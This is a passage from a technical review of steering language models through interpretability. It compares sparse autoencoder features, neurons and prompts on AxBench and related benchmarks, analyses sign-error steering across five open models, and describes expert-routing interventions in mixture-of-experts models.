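To steer with a feature, a researcher can add a multiple of its decoder vector d to the activation, as with any other direction. The alternative is to clamp the feature's activity at a chosen value c, decode, and put the result back into the model. But the reconstruction is imperfect, so this also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. *Where Steering Signals Come From* avoids the problem by adding the decoder vector directly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp the feature but add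 the reconstruction error back afterwards. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels, which leaves

x' = x + (c − a_f)d

where a_f is the feature's original activity. In the example, clamping the feature at 5 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a dose that depends on how active the feature already is.

This training does not reward a feature for influencing the model's output. A feature can help reconstruct activations by encoding which word the model has just read, even if later layers make little use of that information in predicting the next word.

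### Labels describe the text that activates a feature

Neuronpedia, a public database, automatically labels an autoencoder's features by giving a language model the passages that activate each feature and asking for a summary. The label describes when the feature is active. It is at best indirect evidence of what steering would do, because it doesn't come from an experiment that changes the feature.

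The labels don't always describe the activating text correctly either. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected groups of features that were active together in Gemma 2 2B. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages had labels about programming.

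### Separate scores for detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a range of methods could detect and produce concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels. The tests used 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

For detection, each method scored passages for the presence of the concept. To make detection harder, some passages without the concept used a related word in another sense. For steering, each method had to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five.

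A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The table shows averages over both models and all four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
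| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
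| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six answers steered with features scored above zero. The difference of averages did better than the features at both tasks.

The linear probe had almost the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison among features by using labelled examples to pick the one that best detected each concept. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, so the better detectors were not better places to intervene.

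The detection scores should be read with some caution, because counting words, without using the model's activations, gave an AUROC of 0.914. Much of the detection task may therefore be possible from vocabulary alone.

AxBench also tests a feature and its label together. If the label is wrong, steering with the feature will fail to produce the stated concept, even if it produces something else. The other methods avoid this problem because they learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the features' performance.

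### Why the comparison has to include a prompt

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. This requires no autoencoder and no choice of layer or steering strength. An engineer who wants a model to mention baseball would naturally try asking for it first. A comparison with no intervention alone would be very easy for steering to win, because an ordinary answer seldom mentions an arbitrary concept.

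Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison can seem unfair, since training taught the model to follow prompts. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether a feature represents a concept. It matters less to an engineer, who can use the model's ability to follow prompts either way. Steering might still be worthwhile where prompts fail, for instance because users can override them, but AxBench doesn't test this.

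### An input score and an output score

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench underrated autoencoders because it used the wrong features. They distinguish features that mainly reflect the model's input from features that mainly affect its output.

Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. To find these tokens, they normalize the feature's decoder vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and take the 20 highest logits.

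The input score measures whether the same tokens activate the feature. The researchers take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and record the most activating token in each:

input score = (top activating tokens that are on the list) / (all top activating tokens)

The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activity by ten times the activity of the most active feature. They then find the listed token with the best rank r among the model's predictions, and its probability p:

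P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

|V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma 2. A token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996, so in practice the output score is close to the gain in probability.

The input and output scores can differ greatly, as they do for feature 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2. The top tokens on its list are spellings of "primary". About 82% of its top activating tokens are on the list, which gives an input score of 0.822. But strengthening the feature with the neutral prompt hardly changes the probability of any listed token, and the output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering didn't make the model write "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

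Feature 8827 in layer 22 has the opposite pattern. Its list begins with forms of "hair", but none of its top activating tokens are on the list, so its input score is 0. Its output score is 0.808. At a suitable dose, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at a higher dose it repeated "hair".

To see how common this is, Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between often scored low on both. Only a few scored high on both, and steering with these often had odd effects. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

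A low output score rules out one simple kind of causal effect, but the feature may still change the text in other ways. Strengthening the "primary" feature did change the text, but "school" was not among the tokens its decoder vector directly promoted. A feature for politeness or sarcasm might also change an answer without favouring any particular 20 tokens.

### What the filter gains

Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and reran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model. The last four rows are AxBench's original results.

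| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| All features, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report comes from comparing their filtered features with AxBench's original figures. Their own unfiltered run already scored much higher than AxBench's, a difference they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that run, the strictest filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

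Each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. The filtered scores therefore cover only the remaining concepts, while the LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores cover all 500. If the remaining concepts are easier to produce, LoRA and ReFT-r1 would probably score higher on them too. A fair comparison would test every method on the same reduced set.

In a separate, better-controlled experiment, Arad and colleagues counted how often the 20 listed tokens appeared in steered text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 tokens per text to 1.1–1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. The filter also helped among late-layer features, so the higher output scores of late layers don't fully explain the gain. The score and the outcome use the same token list, so the experiment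 mainly shows that an effect measured on one prompt carries over to others.

### Better labels also help

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026 by changing the feature labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they found the posts in which it was active on a large enough share of tokens, then looked for a tag that matched those posts. They discarded rare tags and any feature with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

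In Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompts. Leaving out the output score reduced performance only modestly. This surprised the researchers, because the rest of their procedure relies on when a feature is active. The result counts against a simple rule that a feature's activations are useless for deciding where to steer.

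This result seems to conflict with AxBench, where picking the best detector didn't improve steering. The results may differ because AxBench needed a feature for every concept, however poor the best match, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from many features and tags. Some features may both detect and produce a concept, and looking for very close matches to a tag could be a good way to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags were also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompts did better with them too. They also tuned their procedure by looking at steering results, so causal evidence affected the selection indirectly, though they excluded layer 17 and four of the forums from the tuning.

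### Features compared with plain neurons

Better selection might not be enough if autoencoder features are the wrong units to intervene on. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared these features with neurons, using "neuron" to mean an individual coordinate of any activation vector, including those outside feed-forward layers.

Their tests use patching. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the variable might be the position of the right answer. If a set of features carries that position, replacing their values with those from another question should make the model choose the option in the position of the other question's right answer. The researchers trained a mask to select the features whose replacement best produced the intended answers, and did the same for neurons. They also tested distributed alignment search, which learns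 its own directions. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the intended answer, averaged over layers.

| Variable and model | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer to a science question, Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the answer to a science question, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 63 | 64 |
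| Language of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 57 | 48 |

Across these tasks, autoencoder features were at best one point better than neurons on average, and often clearly worse. The mask selected both kinds of unit by their causal effect, not by labels or activations, so neither poor labels nor selection by activation can explain this result. Mueller and colleagues tested a narrower ability than AxBench did, changing one variable while leaving others alone, so features could still be useful for producing a topic in free text.

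*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition based on the benchmark, in which nonlinear ways of dividing up an activation produced substantial improvements. Such methods need the controls that Sutter and colleagues' work suggests, because a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation being attributed to the model.

### Steering with a few neurons

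If plain neurons do as well as features, an engineer might steer with neurons directly. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this with coordinates of attention heads' outputs, using a four-step method.

1. Record each neuron's average activity on prompts that show the model how to do a task, and on prompts that don't. The difference, a′, gives a likely size for the change.
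2. Estimate how strongly the right answer's logit responds to a small change in each neuron, and multiply this by a′ to estimate the neuron's effect.
3. Select the neurons with the largest estimated effects.
4. Adjust the selection and the strength of each change repeatedly, measuring the effects again with the current changes in place.

The researchers tested 12 short tasks, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt or any intervention, average accuracy ranged from 1% to 28%, depending on the model and type of task. Changing 64 neurons raised it to 86–98%. In many tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were enough.

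Repeated adjustment contributed much of this. With the first selection of 64 neurons and the same strength for all, average accuracy was only 53–74%. When the researchers changed neurons one at a time, some of those with the largest predicted benefits lowered the right answer's logit. An estimated causal effect is therefore a better starting point than activity alone, but researchers still need to check it by making the change.

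The main comparisons don't include random neurons whose strengths were tuned equally well. This omission matters because Wang and Veitch found that a trained edit can succeed in many places. Restricting the method to a single layer made little difference with 64 or more neurons, but with fewer neurons, spreading them across layers worked much better. This fits the pattern for truthfulness heads, where location mattered more when the edit was small.

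Ernst and colleagues also ran AxBench's steering test, using from 64 neurons up to as many as the residual stream has dimensions. With the largest number, their method did about as well as recent steering methods that change the whole vector. It did about as well with 1,024 neurons, and with 64 it still matched some older baselines. The result for 4 to 32 neurons applies only to the short tasks, where the researchers scored a single token.

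Some of the selected neurons weren't specific to one concept. The researchers successfully steered 150 concepts using 256 neurons for each, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of these interventions. These neurons may help the model produce many kinds of content, which makes them useful for steering but poor evidence of where any one concept is stored.

Deng and colleagues had similar success with groups of autoencoder features, which they chose partly by how much removing them changed the output. They got Gemma 2 2B to answer a question about China's language with "English" by removing the group for China and strengthening the group for Nigeria. Switching countries this way worked in 96% of cases, but switching verbs in tasks such as forming the past tense worked in only 48%.

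### Choosing a feature by what it does

Prompting remains ahead in the AxBench comparison. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompting baseline on Gemma 2 9B and got 1.079, almost the same as the original result. With better selection and labelling, autoencoder features now score closer to LoRA, though on different sets of concepts. They are still not close to prompting. All these comparisons use Gemma 2 models from 2024. Prompting did much better in the 9B model than in the 2B one, so it may be harder for steering to match in larger models.

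Anyone who still wants to steer with a feature can reasonably shortlist candidates by the text that activates them, but the final choice should rest on each feature's measured effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that the features with the best activation statistics were not the best ones to choose. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared two ways of selecting features by their effect. In three models, ranking features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token worked better than using the output score, and both worked better than no selection.

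*Look Before You Steer* (2026) combines the two steps. It shortlists the 300 features whose activity rises most on the task, then discards those that barely change the model's output probabilities when clamped. Even then, in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 didn't respond sufficiently at any strength in the tested range. A measurable effect on the output therefore doesn't show that a feature will steer the model at a practical strength. It also doesn't rule out side effects, which have been a problem with features for refusal.

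## Sign errors in mathematics: the same location, different response to steering

The earlier studies used different models and methods, so it's hard to tell why an intervention worked in one and failed in another. In the preprint *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) used one procedure to locate where five open models choose between a plus and a minus sign, then applied the same kind of intervention to all five. The models made the choice at similar depths, but the share of signs that the intervention changed ranged from 4% to 93%.

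### One wrong sign in an otherwise correct solution

The models calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals by parts. Calculating a determinant means adding and subtracting products of the matrix entries in a fixed pattern, and integration by parts introduces a new minus sign at each step. In one solution, Qwen 2.5 72B got every product right but wrote a minus before the third term of a determinant, where the pattern requires a plus, so its answer was 323 instead of 83.

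The other models were Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected 3,253 solutions, of which 1,528 contained a sign error and 1,725 were correct. They used 1,000 to choose the layers and the direction, and held back the other 2,253 for testing. Before scoring each model on the held-out cases, they recorded in a dated repository the layers chosen for that model, their predictions, and a pass mark for most of the predictions. This practice, called preregistration, stops researchers from trying many layers or thresholds and then reporting only those that worked.

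In each test, the researchers gave the model its own solution up to the token before the sign and intervened at that token. They measured the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model originally wrote minus the logit of the other sign, and counted a flip if the lead fell below zero.

A flip therefore shows only which of two signs scores higher at one token, not whether the model would reach the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue writing in a few cases and got similar results, but at high doses the solutions often ended without a readable answer. The test also requires already knowing where the mistake is.

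### Where the models choose the sign

The researchers located the choice with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had to answer at that point. They took the layer with the largest lead as the location. This layer was in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and task.

These figures cover only errors in which the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the final layer. Without that filter, the share of held-out determinant errors that peaked in roughly the last quarter was 95% in Phi, 79% in Llama, 61% in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. Phi also has by far the largest leads. A large final lead makes a clear late peak more likely and the sign harder to flip, so its large leads could explain both of Phi's extreme results.

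Correct signs generally peaked as late as incorrect ones, so a late peak isn't specific to mistakes. Gemma's determinants were the main exception. On 48 plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right, four of the five peaked in the last quarter every time.

The researchers then used direct logit attribution to find the MLP layers that added most to the lead. In Llama these included layers 77 and 79, and in Phi layers 37 and 39. Layers are numbered from 0, so 79 and 39 are the models' last layers. By this measure, the lead is not well localized in Phi. Phi's two chosen layers supplied only 19% of the MLP layers' positive contributions on determinants and 26% on integrals, and more than ten other layers supplied the rest.

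### Subtracting the sign direction

The sign direction v comes from the model's weights. The researchers took the unembedding vector for "−", subtracted the one for "+", adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling step and scaled it to unit length. They then changed the output h of two late layers:

h' = h − α(v·h)v

At a dose α of 1, this is ordinary ablation of the direction. Higher doses reverse the sign of the output's reading along v. For example, at a dose of 3, a reading of 2 becomes 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. The size of the change therefore depends on the size of the original reading.

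The table gives the results at a dose of 3 for held-out cases in which the model wrote a minus. The "late" columns give the share of filtered errors that peaked in the last quarter.

| Model | Determinants: late | Determinants: flipped | Integrals: late | Integrals: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) |
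| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Including the cases used to choose the layers, steering flipped 6 of 173 signs on determinants and 4 of 108 on integrals in Phi. It flipped signs far more often in Mistral, whose errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers almost as reliably as Phi's. A late peak therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work. But the share of errors that peaked late differs too little between the models to show whether depth predicts the effect of steering. The rewrite scores of Hase and colleagues had the same problem.

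The 93% comes from only 14 cases, and some flips introduced errors. In 9 of Llama's 42 determinant flips, the solution's original error was elsewhere, and the flip replaced a correct minus sign at the tested position with a wrong sign.

As a control, Agarwal and colleagues made changes of the same size in a random direction. These flipped 1 of 923 signs across both batches, so a general disturbance can't explain the results. However, this control is easy to beat, because the sign direction is defined by its effect on the difference between the two logits, while a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually have almost no effect on that difference. Subtracting the sign direction in middle layers also did very little, but those layers may not push much along that direction anyway. Applying the same subtraction to randomly chosen late layers would be a stricter test of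 whether the chosen layers matter.

### What the preregistration covered

The researchers scored 29 preregistered predictions, and 23 passed, including one that Phi would hardly respond to steering on new cases. The location alone gave no reason to expect this. The prediction probably rested on Phi's response in the first batch, where steering flipped only 1 of 51 determinant signs.

Two of the main results are less well protected against choices made after seeing the data. The team added Llama's determinant steering later and labelled it exploratory. For Gemma, the preprint is inconsistent about which layers the team had fixed in advance. According to the scorecard, they were layers 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. According to another appendix, 58 and 60 were the original choice. The team steered layers 58 and 60, so Gemma's flip rates may not be a clean test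 on new data.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablating one layer at a time usually changed the lead very little. Redundancy can explain this even if no layer reacts to the loss of another. Suppose the lead starts at −1 and three layers each add 2, for a final lead of 5. Removing one layer leaves 3, and removing two leaves 1, so the model still writes the same sign. Removing all three leaves −1, and the model writes the other sign. A researcher who tested each layer separately would conclude that none was necessary, although together they determine the sign.

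In self-repair, as with backup attention heads, the remaining components change what they do. Suppose removing the first layer makes the third add 3.4 instead of 2. The lead is then 4.4, compared with 3 under simple redundancy, so the third layer has recovered 70% of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation of about this size in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less after this ablation. The model was never trained with parts randomly switched off, so it hadn't learned to compensate that way.

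Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several models, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

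Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from other components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn that the figure is imprecise. A researcher can check for this effect by keeping the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

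Agarwal and colleagues attribute their weak single-layer effects to redundant layers compensating for one another. But their figures suggest that simple redundancy explains most of the result in Llama. On held-out integrals, ablating five layers together lowered the average lead from 14.6 to 7.5, a drop of 7.1. Ablating the two strongest layers separately lowered it by 3.5 and 2.6. These drops add up to 6.1, which leaves only 1.0 for the other three layers to account for.

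Compensation is more plausible in Qwen's results on determinants. Ablating five layers together lowered the lead by 2.5, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. That sum is at most 2.3, since no single layer lowered the lead by more than 0.46. But the difference is small, and the chosen layers are close to the end of the network, where few later layers remain to compensate.

### Phi's large leads

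In the first batch of determinant errors, Phi's median lead for the written sign over the other was 17.8 logits, which makes the written sign about 50 million times as probable. The medians for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were roughly 5.5 to 7.5 logits, and Mistral's was lower. On integrals, most of Phi's leads were between 28 and 32 logits.

At a dose of 3, steering lowered Phi's lead on determinants by an average of 8.8 logits, about twice as much as in Llama (4.5) and far more than in Mistral (0.7). Mistral's signs still flipped more often because many of its leads were close to zero. Phi therefore passes a causal test based on the lead, but the intervention is not useful at this dose because the sign almost always stays the same.

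At this dose, the strongest version of the intervention reduced Phi's lead on determinants to about 58% of its original size. A lead of 17.8 would fall to about 10.3, which is far from flipping the sign. The only two signs that flipped in this experiment had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

Steering can flip a sign that has a large lead if the push is larger. Llama's held-out integral errors had an average lead of 14.6, but steering lowered the lead by an average of 20.7 in the cases where Llama wrote a minus, and 13 of the 14 signs flipped. Phi's signs also flipped more often at much higher doses. At a dose of 12, changing one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant signs, and changing another flipped 29 of 40 integral signs. So the direction can control Phi's signs, but only with a push strong enough to make side effects a greater concern.

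Agarwal and colleagues also cite redundancy to explain Phi's resistance, since about 15 late layers push towards the written sign. When they replaced the outputs of the top 15 layers with averages, the written sign's lead on determinants fell by only 1.3 logits. Redundancy among these layers can't explain this result by itself, because replacing all of them should then have reversed the sign, as removing all the contributing layers did in the three-layer example. Attention or self-repair may have maintained the lead.

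The ablation may also have been too weak. Phi wrote a minus in most cases, so an average output could still contain much of the usual push towards minus. Removing the sign direction at just two layers and switching off some attention heads lowered the lead by 6.7 logits on held-out determinants, which suggests the choice of ablation mattered.

In another control on held-out determinants, ablating the five layers selected for Phi lowered the lead by 0.2 logits on average, while ablating random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.7. Phi's choice may happen late in the network, but this experiment gives no evidence that the selected layers are especially important for it.

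The size of the lead can be measured from an ordinary run of the model, although the researchers write that both it and the amount of redundancy are measurable only by intervening. Direct logit attribution also shows how widely the contributions are spread, but it can't show how other layers would respond to an ablation. An engineer could therefore have seen before steering that Phi would need an unusually large push. It is harder to predict how large a push a given dose will produce, but a trial at a low dose might help to estimate this.

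### The same dose on correct answers

An intervention that flips a wrong minus sign could be correcting mistakes or suppressing minus signs in general. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues applied it at the same strength to correct solutions. The table combines the results for incorrect and correct solutions.

| Model and task | Minus signs flipped in solutions with an error | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
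|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Gemma, integrals | 33 of 61 | 64 of 175 | 0 of 25 |
| Mistral, determinants | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Mistral, integrals | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 | 79 of 85 |
| Phi, determinants | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |
| Phi, integrals | 4 of 108 | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |
| Llama, determinants | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
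| Llama, integrals | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen, determinants | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Qwen, integrals | 13 of 35 | 0 of 50 | no cases |

The clearest example is Llama on determinant problems, where the intervention broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs but none of the 72 correct plus signs. It therefore acts on minus signs rather than on mistakes. Because Llama solved 81% of these problems, using the intervention on all of them would probably break many more signs than it repaired.

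Besides removing minus signs, the intervention can also remove plus signs. If a layer pushes towards plus, its reading along v is negative, and the same formula pushes it back towards minus. This may be why the intervention also flipped 29 of 68 wrong plus signs in Llama's determinants. Llama's correct signs generally had larger leads than its wrong ones. These leads may have protected the correct plus signs, but they didn't protect the correct minus signs.

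Qwen's integrals are an encouraging exception. Steering repaired 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of the 50 correct ones, possibly because the correct signs had larger leads over the alternative. If so, an intervention can mostly affect errors even when its direction carries no information about what is correct. But the sample is small, and none of Qwen's integral cases had a plus sign, so the test can't show how the same amount of steering would affect one.

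Patching gave further evidence that the chosen layers represent which sign the model writes, not whether that sign is correct. When the researchers replaced the output of Llama's layer 79 with its average over correct determinant solutions, 27 of 189 wrong signs flipped. But the correct solutions had a different mix of plus and minus signs than the wrong ones. When the researchers averaged only over correct solutions with the same written sign as the wrong one, 8 flipped.

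### Stamps and amplifiers

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of layer explains which models respond to steering. They call a layer a stamp if it pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes, and an amplifier if it strengthens the sign the model is about to write. When Qwen correctly writes a plus in a determinant, its layer 75 still pushes towards minus by an average of 1.0 logit. In the same situation, Llama's layer 79 pushes towards plus by 3.4 logits.

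They conclude that subtraction works better on stamp layers than on amplifier layers. Phi's results fit, because its layer 39 is an amplifier and its signs rarely flipped. Llama's results don't fit, because its layer 79 is an amplifier on both tasks, yet 35% of its minus signs flipped on determinants and 81% on integrals across both batches. The rates were lower for Qwen, the clearest stamp, at 28% and 37%. Gemma's results also contradict the rule. Its layer 58 acts as a stamp on determinant errors and an amplifier on integral errors, but steering worked better on the integrals.

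The formula also gives no obvious reason for amplifiers to resist subtraction. When a model writes a minus, both kinds of layer push towards minus, and subtraction reverses that push in both. Whether the sign flips depends on how large the total reduction is relative to the lead. This explanation fits the results for Phi, Llama and Mistral better than layer type does. Layer type may be more useful for predicting side effects on plus signs. Subtraction flipped almost none of the wrong plus signs in Qwen and Gemma, whose determinant layers act as stamps on errors, but 43% of those in Llama. Because this pattern comes from only five models, it is also a hypothesis to test on new ones, using doses that lower the lead by the same proportion in each.

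## Expert routing: what changes when tokens are sent to chosen experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate networks and their use is easy to record, so changing the routing seems like an unusually clean way to change the output. In the most carefully controlled study so far, forcing tokens onto chosen experts turned program code into strings of digits. The same method made religious words several times more probable but barely changed the text the model wrote.

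### How a router picks experts

At each mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies the token's hidden state h by a matrix W to get one score per expert:

r = Wh

The k experts with the highest scores process the token. A softmax over their scores gives each one a gate weight g, and the layer's output y is the weighted sum of their outputs f(h):

g_j = e^(r_j) / Σ e^(r_i), summing over the selected experts

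y = Σ g_j f_j(h)

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers, has 128 experts in each layer and selects eight for each token. Some other models apply the softmax to all the experts before selecting, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and selects two. The experts that scored 2 and 1 get gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a researcher adds a bias of 4 to the lowest score, it becomes 3, so that expert displaces the one that scored 1 and gets a weight of 0.73. A bias of 8 leads to the same selection but raises the forced expert's weight to 0.99. A bias large enough to guarantee that an expert is used therefore also changes its weight, and researchers have to separate the effect of selecting the expert from the effect of changing its weight.

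### What experts specialize in

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute experts' apparent specialization in subjects such as medicine or law to the geometry of hidden states. Because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, and so tend to go to the same experts. They confirmed this in five models, but also found that tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores. On this account, texts about one subject share experts because their hidden states are alike, and the routing adds no further explanation. Routing patterns can also be hard to interpret. When different models solved the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

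In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) agree that single experts process unrelated content, but they find more order in paths, the sequences of highest-scoring experts that tokens visit over several layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, a colon takes one path in a Python type annotation and another in a clock time. They also recorded paths through nine layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

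The two accounts are compatible. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹ (about 35 trillion) possible paths through nine layers, so tokens that share a path were sent to the same expert in all nine layers. Such tokens probably have similar hidden states, as Wang and colleagues would expect, even if each expert on the path also serves many other purposes.

Ye and colleagues also split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. When they clustered tokens by the part that affects routing, ten tokens sampled from a cluster included 4.3 different tokens on average. When they clustered by the other part, the average was 1.1, so those clusters mostly grouped repetitions of the same token. This suggests that routing depends more on a token's function than on its surface form. Ye and colleagues did not test whether changing a token's path would change what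 the model does.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how many subjects one expert covers. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted its use and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 topics. A specialized expert's features would all fall under one topic, while a random assignment would cover 16.6 on average. The experts covered an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so they were somewhat more coherent than chance but far from specialized in a single subject. One expert was active on both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Promoting an expert because it is active on medical text will therefore promote its other functions too.

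In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) found that single experts can still have specific effects. They used small language models with 76–84 million parameters, in which each expert responds to one direction and writes along another, much like a single neuron. Steering towards an expert associated with time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Rewriting the output vector of an expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

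Their results for blocking experts are less convincing. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time words by 34% and of place names by 23%, but had almost no effect on numbers or on connectives such as "moreover". Blocking a random expert never had any effect, but each layer has 1,024 experts and a token uses about 12 of them, so a random expert was almost certainly idle. A fairer control would block a random expert that the token was using. Even in these models, Ternovtsii and Bilak classed only about 15% of experts as clear specialists. Standard experts are far larger networks that can do many things at once.

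### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether the paths that Ye and colleagues described can control a model's output. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and built and used each path in three steps.

1. Run the model on a few tokens that clearly express the target, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith", and record each token's highest-scoring expert at every layer.
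2. At each layer, take the expert that comes up most often as the target expert.
3. While the model writes, add 8 to the target expert's score in layers 16 to 31. The router still picks the other seven experts as usual.

Their basic control is a random path, which gives the same bias to one randomly chosen expert per layer.

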